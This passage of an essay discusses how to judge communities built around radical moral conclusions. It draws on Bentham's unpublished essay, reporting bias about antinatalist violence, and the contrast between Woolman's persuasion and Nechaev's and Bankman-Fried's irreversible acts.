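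Bentham's conclusion changed nothing at the time because he feared for his reputation and did not publish the essay. England hanged men for the offence until 1835, and Parliament legalised private sex between men over 21 in England and Wales only in 1967. The essay did not appear in full until 1978, so Bentham did not cause the change in opinion. Later campaigners reached similar conclusions by other routes.

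Bentham worked on this question largely alone, with no leader or group to encourage him. The case also does not show that his method is generally reliable. He took a very lenient view of mothers who killed their newborns, arguing that such killings frighten nobody else, and most people still reject that conclusion.

### What case histories can show

Nearly everyone who has heard of antinatalism since 2025 knows about the bombing, but few know about the antinatalists who have just chosen not to have children. This difference in attention can mislead people about which ideas are dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of one community's 100,000 members become violent, and 2 of another's 1,000 do. If the press reported every case, readers would hear about violence in the first community five times as often, although members of the second were twenty times as likely to become violent.

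Even the number of members in the real communities is uncertain. Giving What We Can knows how many people have signed its pledge, but not how many people Singer persuaded who never signed. Nobody counted the readers of *What Is to Be Done?* To find out whether a community makes its members more dangerous, researchers would also need to compare them with similar people who never joined. Young men commit a large share of violent crime everywhere, so a community of mostly young men would have a higher rate than the general population whatever its members believed.

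The comforting cases are a biased sample too. People remember the Quakers and Bentham because they now agree with them, and have forgotten most of the sects and pamphleteers whose radical moral conclusions never caught on. Present opinion is also an imperfect guide, as Moorhouse and MacAskill point out, because any society will think history has been moving towards its own values. Someone in 1700 who used common opinion to decide which radicals were mistaken would have condemned the Germantown protesters. An effective altruist can fairly say that concern for insects may look as right in two centuries as the Germantown protest does now, but a defender of efilism can say the same of efilism, so the comparison does not help decide between them.

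It is easier to judge how people acted on their conclusions. Woolman tried to change slave-owners' minds, and anyone who thought him mistaken could ignore him. Nechaev and Bankman-Fried made irreversible choices for people who had not agreed to them, and hid what they were doing. Someone who is sure of a radical conclusion may still be wrong, and if she uses only persuasion and her own money, her mistake will usually do less harm. That is a reason for caution about methods, whether or not the conclusion is right. But enslaved people, who were right about slavery, could hardly have been expected to wait for their owners to agree.

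Case histories are also poor evidence of causation, because people drawn to a radical argument were often young, isolated, angry or unhappy before they encountered it. As with philosophers, researchers would learn more by following members from the time they joined, including those who later left. This is no longer possible for the Russian nihilists, and it would be difficult with online forums, where members use false names and can disappear without explanation.
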